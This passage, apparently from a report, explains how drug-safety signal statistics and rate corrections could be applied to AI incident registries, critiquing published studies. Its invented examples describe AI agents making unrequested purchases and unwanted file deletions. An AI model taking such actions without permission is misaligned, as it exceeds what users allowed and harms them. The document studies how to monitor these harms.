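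To check for this effect, called masking, Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without any reports about the product that might be causing it. If the rival had 1,000 reports before the video, ten of them about unrequested actions, leaving out all 1,500 of its reports leaves 85 reports of unrequested actions out of 8,500 for the remaining systems, and X's PRR returns to 4.0.

A surge of unrelated reports about X itself can also lower the PRR. If 500 users complained about an outage, the 20 reports of unrequested actions would be 2% of X's 1,000 reports, and the PRR would drop to 2.0, which is the threshold.

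In medicine, serious masking seems to be uncommon in large databases and mainly a problem for rarely reported events, according to *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*. That study compared ADHD drugs with one another, and methylphenidate supplied 51.3% of the reports. When the researchers used methylphenidate alone as the comparison, the signals for the other drugs grew 4.8-fold. When they compared methylphenidate with all drugs given to children, it still had no strong signal, so masking by its own reports did not explain the lack of one.

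AI reports could well be more prone to masking than drug reports because so many concern a few companies. Four companies accounted for over three-quarters of Chincholikar and Chawla's sample. By comparison, *A stratification method based on clustering for the minimization of data masking* treats two antibiotics as dominant in a Chinese database because they supplied 6.2% and 4.4% of the reports.

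Concentration also limits what the IC and EBGM can detect. If one chatbot supplied half of all the reports in a registry, its expected count for any harm would be at least half its observed count, so the raw ratio of observed to expected reports could never exceed 2. Even a harm that only this chatbot caused would be very unlikely to reach the usual EBGM threshold. The PRR and ROR don't have this ceiling because they exclude the chatbot's own reports from the comparison group.

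### Publicity, duplicates and unlike products

Publicity can create a flag as well as hide one. Suppose a newspaper describes system X's unrequested purchases, and 40 users report similar incidents that they would otherwise have ignored. X now has 60 such reports out of 540, and its PRR rises from 4.0 to about 11, though its behaviour has not changed. This stimulated reporting can spread to similar products. After the withdrawal of cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, reports of severe muscle breakdown with other statins also increased. Cutroneo and colleagues note that recent studies have found the effect less important for signal detection than earlier studies did.

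They suggest following the ratio over time to see whether it rose after the publicity. For AI reports, the date of each incident would also help. If most of the 40 new reports describe purchases from before the article, the article probably brought old incidents to light. Analysts shouldn't discard those reports, because the incidents may be real and the earlier count may have been too low.

Duplicates inflate a ratio more directly. The analysis of diabetes and weight-loss drugs started with 21.6 million records and removed 3.4 million, about 16%, by keeping one record for each case number. This method misses duplicates when two people report the same event under different case numbers. Cutroneo and colleagues expect some duplicates to survive any automatic cleaning and advise analysts to look for them when reading flagged cases. If 12 of X's 20 reports described one widely shared incident,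 X would have nine incidents in 489 reports and a PRR of 1.8, below the threshold.

False flags also arise because products differ in who uses them and for what. *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications* (Zhong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) screened reports about fenfluramine, a treatment for severe childhood epilepsy. Seizures were among the events that passed all its thresholds. Some may have been side effects, but children with severe epilepsy have seizures anyway, and the ratio cannot separate the two.

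System X could have the same problem if it is an agent and most of the other systems are chatbots that cannot buy or delete anything. Suppose 7,500 of the other reports concern chatbots and 15 of those describe unrequested actions, while 2,000 concern agents and 80 of those do. Unrequested actions then account for 4% of reports about other agents, the same share as for X, so the PRR among agents is 1.0 and X is typical of agents in this respect.

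Hammad and colleagues describe a medical case of this kind. Early screening linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury. The signal disappeared when researchers compared these drugs with alternatives for similar patients, and later studies suggested that they may protect the kidneys.

A narrower comparison can also remove a true flag. Many cancer drugs damage the heart, so a new one that does may look normal when compared only with other cancer drugs. Likewise, comparing AI agents only with each other would hide a fault they all share. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend screening against the full database first and using narrower comparisons as a check. An AI registry could run both comparisons if each report recorded what the system was able to do.

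### A high ratio is neither a risk nor a cause

The PRR of 4.0 does not mean that X is four times as likely as other systems to take unrequested actions. Suppose X's 20 reports came from 10 million sessions. A rival, system Y, had 1 million sessions and 1,000 reports, ten of them about unrequested actions. Y's PRR is 0.9, so no analyst would flag it. Yet if users of both systems report equally often, Y takes unrequested actions five times as often per session as X. Regulators who ranked the two systems by PRR would therefore give priority to the safer one.

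Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004), in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, accept that the PRR does not estimate relative risk but argue that the ROR can, if analysts treat the database as a case-control study. In such a study, researchers compare how common a drug's use is among people with a disease and people without it. Here, reports of other harms would stand in for the people without the disease. Those reports would have to reflect how much people use each system, which requires that the system does not affect the other harms and that people report them equally for every system. Rothman and colleagues want analysts to choose the comparison reports accordingly. This is hard to do in an AI registry, where people send in a report because they think the system did something wrong.

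Comparisons of reporting odds ratios (RORs) with better evidence have given mixed results. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes one that found only a weak correlation between RORs and systematic reviews of drug studies, across 125 adverse effects of six drugs. Another found good agreement with observational studies, but it used 15 reactions that were already well established. Testing any detection method on reactions chosen because they are real will tend to make it look good.

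A flag does not establish cause, so experts still have to examine the reports and look for other explanations. The absence of a flag is weak evidence of safety. It can mean that a harm is rare, but also that users don't report it, that other reports mask it, or that the system's other harms are just as common.

### What the PROTECT project found

PROTECT, a European research project that ran from 2009 to 2015, used real data to compare statistics for detecting adverse drug reactions. The European Medicines Agency worked on it with drug companies and other organisations. The researchers chose 220 products, listed their known adverse reactions, and tried 15 detection rules based on five statistics in seven databases. For each rule they measured how many of the known reactions it flagged and how many of its flags were correct.

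No statistic was consistently best, and with suitable thresholds they could all achieve about the same balance between missed reactions and false flags. *PROTECT* (2016), the European Medicines Agency's summary of the results, therefore recommends choosing a statistic that is easy to use and interpret. That advice comes from drug databases. The choice could matter more in an AI registry that one product dominates, because of the ceiling on the IC and EBGM.

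The choice of threshold had a much larger effect than the choice of statistic. Suppose analysts screen 200 pairs, each with an expected count of five and no real excess. If they flag every pair with a proportional reporting ratio of 2 or more, they can expect about six false flags and a 54% chance of catching a harm whose share has truly doubled. Raising the threshold to 3 almost eliminates false flags but cuts the chance of catching the doubled harm to 8%. The right threshold depends partly on how many flags the staff have time to investigate.

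PROTECT also found that a rule's performance varied between databases, so the agency advises testing it on the data it will screen. A registry of AI incidents would need its own list of known failures to run that test. Flags also became less reliable as products aged, which is a reason to tighten the threshold for systems that have been in use for a long time.

Splitting the reports into subgroups often helped. Analysts calculate a separate ratio for each subgroup, such as an age group, and flag the pair if any ratio passes the threshold. In PROTECT, this worked better than stratification, which combines the groups into one adjusted ratio and can hide a harm that affects only children. Splitting by age and by country or continent improved precision most, although in smaller databases greater precision tended to come with more missed reactions. In *Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting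 ratios in the US* (2023), splitting reports by age increased the number of signals from 58 to 78 and improved both sensitivity and precision, while splitting them by seriousness reduced the number of signals to 50.

AI analysts would probably want to split reports by model version, type of user and the tools an agent could access. But if X's 20 reports were spread evenly over five model versions, each version would have four. Hammad and colleagues caution that small subgroups produce unstable ratios and that differences between subgroups may come from who uses the product or who files reports.

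PROTECT also recommended that analysts systematically check a fixed list of serious events. For an AI registry, the list might include an agent sending money to a stranger, and a reviewer would examine that event even if its ratio were unremarkable.

The European Medicines Agency applied several of these ideas to its regular screening reports, which cover more than 1,500 substances. In 2016 it changed the reports' statistic and thresholds and added detailed figures by age group. Kurz (2017), in *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, reports that early results showed fewer false positives and more validated signals. Kurz works for the agency and gives no figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

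### Poor analyses and the READUS-PV checklist

Public databases and free software have made disproportionality easy to calculate and misuse. The number of published disproportionality analyses rose from 40 in 2017 to 180 in 2021, according to *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024). Almost three-quarters contained some form of "spin", such as causal claims that the data could not support.

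Few of the resulting alarms lead to further research. Loke and colleagues found 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs in analyses published from 2017 to 2021, and searched for later studies that tested them. They found no study that confirmed any of the reactions. A later study of one suspected reaction, miscarriage with antiviral drugs, found no link between the drugs and adverse birth outcomes. Doctors who come across the other suspected reactions have no way to tell whether they are real.

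The fenfluramine study shows how an analysis can look more rigorous than it is. Zhong and colleagues required an event to pass all four thresholds, and 145 did. But the formula they label EBGM is the observed count divided by the expected count, without shrinkage, and their IC values are the base-2 logarithms of those ratios. For nervous system disorders, they give an EBGM of 3.53 and an IC of 1.82, which is the base-2 logarithm of 3.53. Even with the correct formula, the four statistics would not be independent evidence, because they are calculated from the same reports. Publicity or a batch of duplicates would distort them all.

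A group of 34 specialists from universities, drug companies and regulators responded with a checklist called READUS-PV. A companion paper, *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024), introduced the checklist, which contains 32 recommendations for the main text of an article and 12 for the abstract. Researchers should name the database and the date they extracted the data, explain how they cleaned it, justify their comparison group and thresholds, and publish the intervals along with the ratios. They should also state that disproportionality alone cannot prove causation or measure how often a harm occurs.

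The checklist makes mistakes easier to see but does not prevent them. Its creators say it does not test whether a study is good or a signal is real. Hammad and colleagues point out that nobody had tried it on past studies to see whether it would have reduced false alarms. They want regulators to lead universities and companies in setting standards for validating signals and making them public.

An AI registry would need similar rules from the start, particularly if outsiders could search it. A company could run hundreds of comparisons, find one that made a competitor look bad and publish only that one. Restricting access would prevent this, but it would also stop independent researchers from finding harms that the regulator had missed. It would be better to let anyone run an analysis and ask them to disclose how many comparisons they made.

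### What an AI registry would need

*Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports* applies the method to skincare products rather than medicines and follows READUS-PV. For five of its signals, the researchers also checked whether the reports came mainly from a few product names and which year had the most reports. Both checks would be useful for AI, where one product or one bad week can account for most reports of a harm.

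AI incident reporting still lacks a shared vocabulary of harms, so the ratios may reflect labeling habits. If X's developer recorded half of the unrequested actions as "user error", X's PRR would fall from 4.0 to 2.0. Inconsistent labels can also inflate the ratio. If only one company uses the label "agent overreach", every report with that label will be about its products, and the ratio will be infinite no matter how well they behave.

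The registry would also need many comparable products, so its operators would first have to define what counts as a product. Several companies may build agents on the same model, and each may change its agent's instructions and tools every few weeks. If reports name both the agent and the model version, analysts can screen for faults in either. A company with only one product can compare its versions. If 15 of 100 complaints about the new version of the file-tidying agent concerned unwanted deletions, compared with 5 of 100 about the old one, the PRR would be 3.0 and chi-squared would be above 4.

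Screening would also require enough reports about each system. The table below uses invented figures for a system whose true share of reports about unrequested actions is 4%, compared with 1% (95 of 9,500) for other systems.

| Reports about the system | Average number about unrequested actions | Chance that the PRR rule flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 32% |
| 100 | 4 | 57% |
| 500 | 20 | About 99% |

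Existing collections of AI incidents are small compared with the Chinese drug database, which averaged 29 records for each combination of drug and reaction it contained. If the 1,597 incidents in the AI Incident Database were spread evenly over 50 systems and 20 kinds of harm, each pairing of system and harm would have fewer than two. Minor complaints from developers could make up much of the difference, since there may be thousands a month about one popular agent.

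More reports would not help detect a harm that grows in every system at once, as could happen when many agents share a model or copy the same design. If unrequested actions tripled in every system in the invented registry, they would account for 60 of X's 540 reports and 285 of the others' 9,690. X's PRR would fall from 4.0 to 3.8 even though three times as many users found an agent had acted without permission. Analysts would notice the increase only if they tracked incidents over time and compared them with the amount of use.

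## Turning report counts into rates of harm

Analysts need rates to follow a harm over time. Abraham and colleagues propose three corrections that bring a count of incidents closer to a rate. The first adds incidents that have happened but not yet reached the database, the second divides by exposure, and the third removes the effect of media attention. The table applies these corrections to the file-tidying agent at the end of April, using invented figures.

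| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received so far | 10 | 12 |
| Share of complaints likely to have arrived | 100% | 60% |
| Complaints after correcting for delay | 10 | 20 |
| Sessions | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Complaints per million sessions | 20 | 20 |
| Effect of a news story on reporting | None | Raises it by half |
| Complaints per million sessions without the publicity | 20 | 13 |

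Complaints appear to have risen by a fifth, but after correcting for delay, they doubled. Growth in sessions accounts for all of that increase, so the rate per session did not change. With the effect of publicity removed, the rate fell by a third. An error in any of these corrections could therefore reverse the conclusion. The last row is still a rate of complaints, and to estimate the rate of deletions from it, the company would need to know what share of deletions users report.

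### Reporting delay

To correct for reporting delays, an analyst needs to know when each harm happened and when somebody reported it. Older incidents show what share of reports usually arrives within one month, two months and so on, and the analyst divides recent counts by that share. Statisticians call this nowcasting. Delays vary widely between harms. In the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving cars, but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021.

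Nowcasting gives wrong estimates when people start reporting faster or more slowly. Suppose the invented company added a complaint button in April, and 90% of that month's complaints now arrive by the end of the month. The true April total is then about 13, so the corrected figure of 20 is about 50% too high. The newest months are usually the most urgent, and their estimates depend most on the correction. Abraham and colleagues multiplied the latest month's count of deepfake incidents by up to five, so one extra news story could add five incidents to the estimate.

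### Exposure

A rate of harm can depend on the exposure unit, such as users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If people sent twice as many messages and the model failed half as often per message, the failure rate per user would stay the same. An engineer comparing two models would probably want the rate per message, while a health official would care more about the rate per user.

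The incidents and the exposure must also cover the same use. Abraham and colleagues counted 39 self-driving incidents in a news-based database between December 2020 and November 2024 and divided them by 23.4 million miles, which gives 1.67 per million miles. But the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California. Mengesha and colleagues used crash reports required by federal rules to estimate 9.4 crashes per million miles in 2024. Human drivers in the United States have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, so self-driving cars look safer than people by the first estimate and more than four times as dangerous by the second. Neither comparison is fair, because police reports, federally required reports and the news-based database cover different events.

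### Media attention

For the last correction, analysts need a measure of publicity. Abraham and colleagues used Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, to estimate how reported deepfake incidents varied with searches for "deepfake". An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88% more reported incidents. But the standard error implies a range from 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many, so the data do not clearly show any media effect.

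A bigger difficulty is that harm causes publicity. If a faulty update deletes thousands of files and newspapers report it, a model that attributes the extra complaints to the coverage will leave part of the real increase in deletions out of its estimate. A company can avoid this by checking a random sample of sessions for unwanted deletions, because news coverage does not affect which sessions it picks.

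Publicity also influences which harms enter a database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, points out that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single reportable event. None of the three corrections can account for harms that nobody reports.

### Checking news reports against California's collision records

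Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to test news-based data. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly collision reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. They describe this period as 85 months, but those dates span only 74, so either the dates or the month count must be wrong.

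The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while collision reports reached 22. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases, based on the number of incidents and the recent trend. In order, the phases are: no recorded incidents, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, persistent and unmitigated, persistent but mitigated, and rare and mitigated. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Here it was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062.

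Part of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, whereas California recorded at least one collision every month, so the phases could not have matched more than 46% of the time. The sources also cover different events. The database includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, and it omits minor collisions that no journalist wrote about. The comparison is good evidence that news reports cannot replace a collision count, but weaker evidence about whether they track the most serious crashes.

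Cruise suspended its driverless taxis in October 2023 after one reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The company's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the news-based measure for the industry rose slightly because of the coverage. An analyst who relied on the news would have missed the drop in collisions.

Incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month while the raw count stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the number of incidents is explained by growth in driving rather than growing danger. They may be right, but a trend of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27), so it is still unclear whether driving became safer.

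### Relying on expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics cannot identify the phases from news reports alone, and that a panel of experts should use the statistics to make the judgement. An expert would know, for example, that Cruise had stopped driving and would not mistake the headlines for more crashes.

However, there is little evidence that a panel would do better. The researchers did not convene one, but read the incident reports themselves, set aside those about Tesla, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its departure in October 2023. They say these events correspond to two of the most important breaks their software found. But in the collision data, the breaks nearest to Cruise's arrival and departure are in December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months before those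 events.

The researchers also knew what the collision data showed before they made these judgements, so they could not test how well someone would do without it. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, an assumption that a safety monitor is supposed to check. They acknowledge that their reasoning detects changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk.

In a proper test, researchers would give several experts only the news reports and ask each one separately when, if ever, the risk changed. They could then compare the answers with one another and with the collision record. If the experts disagreed widely, a regulator would have little reason to prefer their judgment to the formula's result.

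### Deepfakes and the trouble with GitHub stars

There is no official record of deepfakes to check news reports against. Abraham and colleagues took 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and used exposure, media attention and time to model the number expected each month. They then used an algorithm to look for lasting shifts in the gap between the actual and expected numbers. It found one in March 2022, before the raw count surged in 2023. The gap stayed high on average for the remaining 43 months, and they concluded that deepfake harm had become a persistent problem.

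The weakest part of this analysis is the exposure measure. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers used stars on GitHub as a proxy. GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and they can star a project to bookmark it. The researchers added up the stars of eight face-swapping and voice-cloning projects and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. A star doesn't show that anyone ran the software, and one person who did could have made a single joke video or thousands of fraudulent ones. The measure also excludes commercial apps whose code is not on GitHub. The eight projects were the most popular in December 2025, so the measure may give too little weight to tools that people used earlier and abandoned.

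Most of the settings the researchers tried produced a quiet early period and a busier later one, but the date of the change varied. The change came in February 2022 when the weight of stars halved every 6 or 12 months, and in September 2021 when the same check used the original 24 months. With a more sensitive version of the algorithm, the high-risk period began in January 2023, about when the raw count surged. The paper links the March 2022 shift to the release of face-swapping tools including Roop, but its appendix dates Roop's viral success to 2023.

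The exposure measure also affects the most recent result. From February to September 2025 the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the more sensitive analysis put risk close to its historical average because the number of stars had also grown. Abraham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether deepfakes had become less risky or stars had grown faster than incidents. A police force or bank should plan for 13.2 incidents a month, since its workload depends on the number of cases, not the number per star.

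### Narrower questions and permission to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues begin by using their template of population, exposure, harm and period to write a precise monitoring question. For the file-tidying agent, it might be: "Among home users' sessions in which the agent can delete files, how many end in an unwanted deletion each month?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

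1. A direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. A combination of partial sources and proxies.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if the experts cannot agree or their range covers more than a factor of 100.

Overall confidence is only as high as confidence in the weaker estimate. If both estimates are good enough, the analyst compares two periods and assigns one of four trajectories.

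| | Harm per use is rising | Harm per use is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure is rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure is falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Comparing two periods cancels out stable errors. If users report 5% of unwanted deletions in both years, each rate is 20 times too low, but the percentage change between them is correct. The errors don't cancel out if the share reported changes between the two periods.

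This framework allows researchers to leave a trend unclassified. Mengesha and colleagues found that complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. They called the trend in deepfake investment scams unclassifiable, however, because the FBI gave no figures for complaints mentioning AI until 2025 and nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. Given such poor exposure data, this seems more sensible than assigning deepfakes a phase based on GitHub stars.

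### How the chatbot estimate works

Mengesha and colleagues' main case is their estimate that harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm increased from 2024 to 2025 but made up a smaller share of the relevant conversations. They had no direct measurement, so they combined proxies in three steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, the 18% who live in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
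2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, and added up the conversations for each year.
3. They multiplied these by the share of replies that OpenAI's tests had found undesirable. They put it at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure share, so dividing harm by exposure gives back the failure share. The apparent improvement therefore depends entirely on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI warns that it chose test conversations likely to provoke bad replies and that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so the estimates in the millions are probably too high.

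The improvement may also be overstated. The failure share's fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found only 52% fewer undesirable ones from the October version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. If the failure share had dropped by 52% from August onwards, it would have averaged about 43% in 2025 instead of 33%, which is still below the 60% of 2024.

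On the researchers' assumptions, harmful conversations rose from roughly 300,000 in January 2025 to 650,000 in July, then fell to about 125,000 in December as OpenAI replaced its models. An official who saw only the annual totals would think the number was still growing. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

They classified the trajectory as mitigating, with medium confidence, although that category received only 59% of the weight. The 59% figure is deliberately cautious. The researchers guessed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. In simulations based on these guesses, harm per conversation fell in about 82% of runs, rose in 14% and barely changed in the rest. To penalise disagreement, the researchers subtracted the 14% from the 82%. They then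 divided the resulting 68% between mitigating and escalating, and labelled everything else unclassifiable. Under these assumptions, the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation was therefore higher than 59%.

Self-driving cars gave a clearer result because the crash reports were mandatory. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The mitigating trajectory received 91% of the weight. The mileage was still partly guesswork, since the researchers scaled up Waymo's figures using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone puts the 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, still below the 2024 rate.

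### Usage figures that AI companies could publish

Public usage figures are too crude for most of this work. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) combined user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, ChatGPT messages, business spending and the volume of text that models process into one measure of use, which grew 19-fold from 2023 to 2025. Leaving out one series at a time gave estimates from 15-fold to 34-fold. User numbers don't measure how much each person does, and text volume can rise without more tasks being done, because models that reason at length process far more text for the same task.

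Trout and colleagues' index of incidents grew less than fourfold over the same period, so incidents per unit of use appeared to fall by about 80%. That index mixes news reports, lawsuits, banned accounts and content that companies removed or reported. The only comparison that used a single company's figures showed a much smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation reports and actions grew 5.1-fold while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so reports and actions per message fell by only about 12%. Trout and colleagues point out that better detection may have inflated the moderation figures, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

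Companies hold better information. OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations show that it can estimate how often a type of conversation occurs and compare the replies of different model versions. A company that logs what its agents do should also be able to count how often they had the opportunity to cause a particular harm. These are some of the figures it could publish each month:

| Harm | Exposure figure | Useful breakdown |
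|---|---|---|
| Unwanted file deletion | Sessions in which the agent could delete files | Model version, home or business use |
| Unrequested purchase | Sessions in which the agent could spend money | Model version, whether the user had to approve payments |
| Harmful reply about self-harm | Conversations with signs of suicidal thoughts | Model version, age group, length of conversation |

Each conversation should be counted under the model version that replied. OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, so counting them under the model the user selected would attribute their outcomes to the wrong model. If one company supplies the model and another builds the agent, the model's developer may know only how often the agent called the model, while the agent's builder knows what the agent had permission to do. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026)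 therefore recommends getting audit data directly from the organisations that deploy AI systems.

Even with perfect exposure data, we would not know what share of incidents users report. Suppose an old version of the file-tidying agent gets 20 complaints per million sessions and a new version gets 30. If users report between 2% and 8% of deletions, and that share can differ between versions, the new version could be from less than half as harmful as the old one to six times as harmful. Checking a random sample of sessions from each version would narrow this range far more than collecting additional complaints.

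### Privacy and commercial secrecy

A monthly total of sessions reveals almost nothing about any individual unless the group is very small, and a company can merge small groups before publishing. Counting sensitive conversations is more intrusive, because a person or a program has to read them first. OpenAI says its detection system must wrongly flag some conversations to catch a useful share of the truly sensitive ones. A company could limit the intrusion by running an automatic classifier on a random sample and keeping only the totals. It should still tell users that it does this.

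Commercial secrecy is harder to resolve. Usage figures by version and purpose would show competitors which products are selling and how quickly customers switch to a new model. Car companies already have this dispute with regulators. In July 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked Tesla for information including the size of its robotaxi fleet, a basic measure of exposure. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that Tesla responded but requested confidentiality, and that no public version was available. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) made a similar claim for material about eight incidents.

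Other carmakers disclose more than Tesla. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, found that Tesla blacked out the description of events in 99.9% of its driver-assistance crash reports and the software version in virtually all of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of their descriptions, which weakens the argument that such details must stay secret. Redaction can also lead analysts to misidentify the cause of a crash. When unredacted reports on Tesla's robotaxis became public, they suggested that remote human operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

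As a compromise, companies could give regulators the full usage figures and publish an index a few months later, with use in the first month set at 100. Outsiders could then follow the trend for each model version without learning how many customers a company has. They could not compare the safety of two companies' products, so the regulator would have to make that comparison and publish the result.

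## Testing a harm rate repeatedly as evidence arrives

A company with good usage figures will want to compare its incidents with the expected count every week or so, because a single test at the end of the year would leave users exposed to any fault until then. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) suggests monitoring harms this way once screening has flagged them, until analysts can dismiss them or justify a fuller study. But a company that repeats an ordinary test, like the monthly five-complaint rule, will accumulate false alarms.

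### How repeated looks produce false alarms

An analyst who tests at the 5% level accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the tests are repeated. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated this growth for trials that compare two equally good treatments and test the accumulated results at equal intervals.

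| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm if every look uses the 5% level | Level at each look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

An analyst who tests weekly will have run 100 tests after about two years, with a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. If the analyst never stopped testing, a false alarm would eventually be certain. Five tests on five separate months of data have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm, which is higher than the chance for five tests on a growing total. Tests on a growing total reuse the earlier data, so their results tend to agree and the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly.

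Pocock illustrates the correction with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if its organisers had planned five looks at the data. At the last look, the difference in response had a p-value of about 0.04, which would be significant in a trial with one test. But it was above the corrected threshold of 0.0158, and Pocock called the finding interesting but inconclusive.

*Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits a two-page note by McPherson with first explaining the problem with repeated testing in terms that doctors could use. Practice was slow to change. In a survey that Pocock reported four years after the note, 33 of 40 cancer trials had analysed their results before the end, but 22 of the 38 that described their policy on stopping early had no rule for it. Similarly, engineers who check an incident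 dashboard every morning and call a meeting when the line looks high run hundreds of informal tests a year without having chosen an error rate for any of them.

Pocock's correction works only if the analyst decides in advance how many times to test the data. A company whose logs update every minute needs a test that it can apply after every incident.

### Wald's test for counts

In 1945, Abraham Wald described the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which can be applied repeatedly as evidence arrives. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War.

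The analyst compares two hypotheses. If the product adds no risk, the number of incidents c follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the expected count so far. If the product multiplies the risk by some chosen number R, the mean is Rμ. The probability of c incidents when the mean is m is e^(−m) × m^c ÷ c!, so dividing the second probability by the first cancels most of the terms and leaves

likelihood ratio = R^c × e^(−(R − 1)μ)

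Analysts usually work with its natural logarithm:

log ratio = c × ln R − (R − 1) × μ

If R is 2, each incident adds 0.69 to the log ratio and each expected incident subtracts 1. The log ratio rises when incidents arrive well above the expected rate and otherwise falls.

The test has two boundaries, which come from the error rates that the analyst is willing to accept. Suppose monitoring ends with a signal whenever the likelihood ratio reaches a number A. Every sequence of incidents that ends this way is then A times as probable with the added risk as without it. Adding up all such sequences, the probability of a signal from a harmful product must be A times the probability of a signal from a harmless one. The first of these probabilities is the power and the second is the false alarm rate, so A is the power divided by the false alarm rate. The same argument gives the lower boundary, at which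 the analyst stops and concludes that the risk has not risen by the chosen amount. With α for the false alarm rate and β for the probability of missing a real increase, the boundaries are:

- signal when the log ratio reaches ln((1 − β) ÷ α)
- stop without a signal when it falls to ln(β ÷ (1 − α))

Monitoring continues while the ratio is between the two boundaries. The formulas are slightly approximate because each incident makes the ratio jump, so when it crosses the upper boundary, it usually lands a little above it.

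For a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the boundaries are ln 16 = 2.77 and ln 0.21 = −1.56. In the file-tidying example, the company expects two complaints a month, an invented figure, and tests for a doubled risk. Five complaints in the first month give a log ratio of 5 × 0.69 − 2 = 1.47, which is between the boundaries, so the company keeps counting. Three more in the second month bring the log ratio to 1.55, and five more in the third bring it to 3.01, which is above the upper boundary and counts as a signal. If there had been no complaints in the first month, the log ratio would have been −2, below the lower boundary, and the company could have stopped the test then.

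Expected counts can also reflect differences between cases. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a version for hospitals that adjusts the running total for each patient's predicted risk. For the agent, a session that reorganises 10,000 files should add more to the expected count than one that moves three.

### One set of data, two opposite answers

Wald's test requires the analyst to choose R before seeing the data, and that choice can change the result. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes an example from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US programme that connects vaccination records with later diagnoses for more than nine million health plan members. When its investigators began weekly monitoring of a new combination vaccine for children, they had little evidence about what size of increase in risk to look for, so they tested the same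 data for a 20% increase and for a doubling. One test signalled a safety problem, while the other indicated no added risk.

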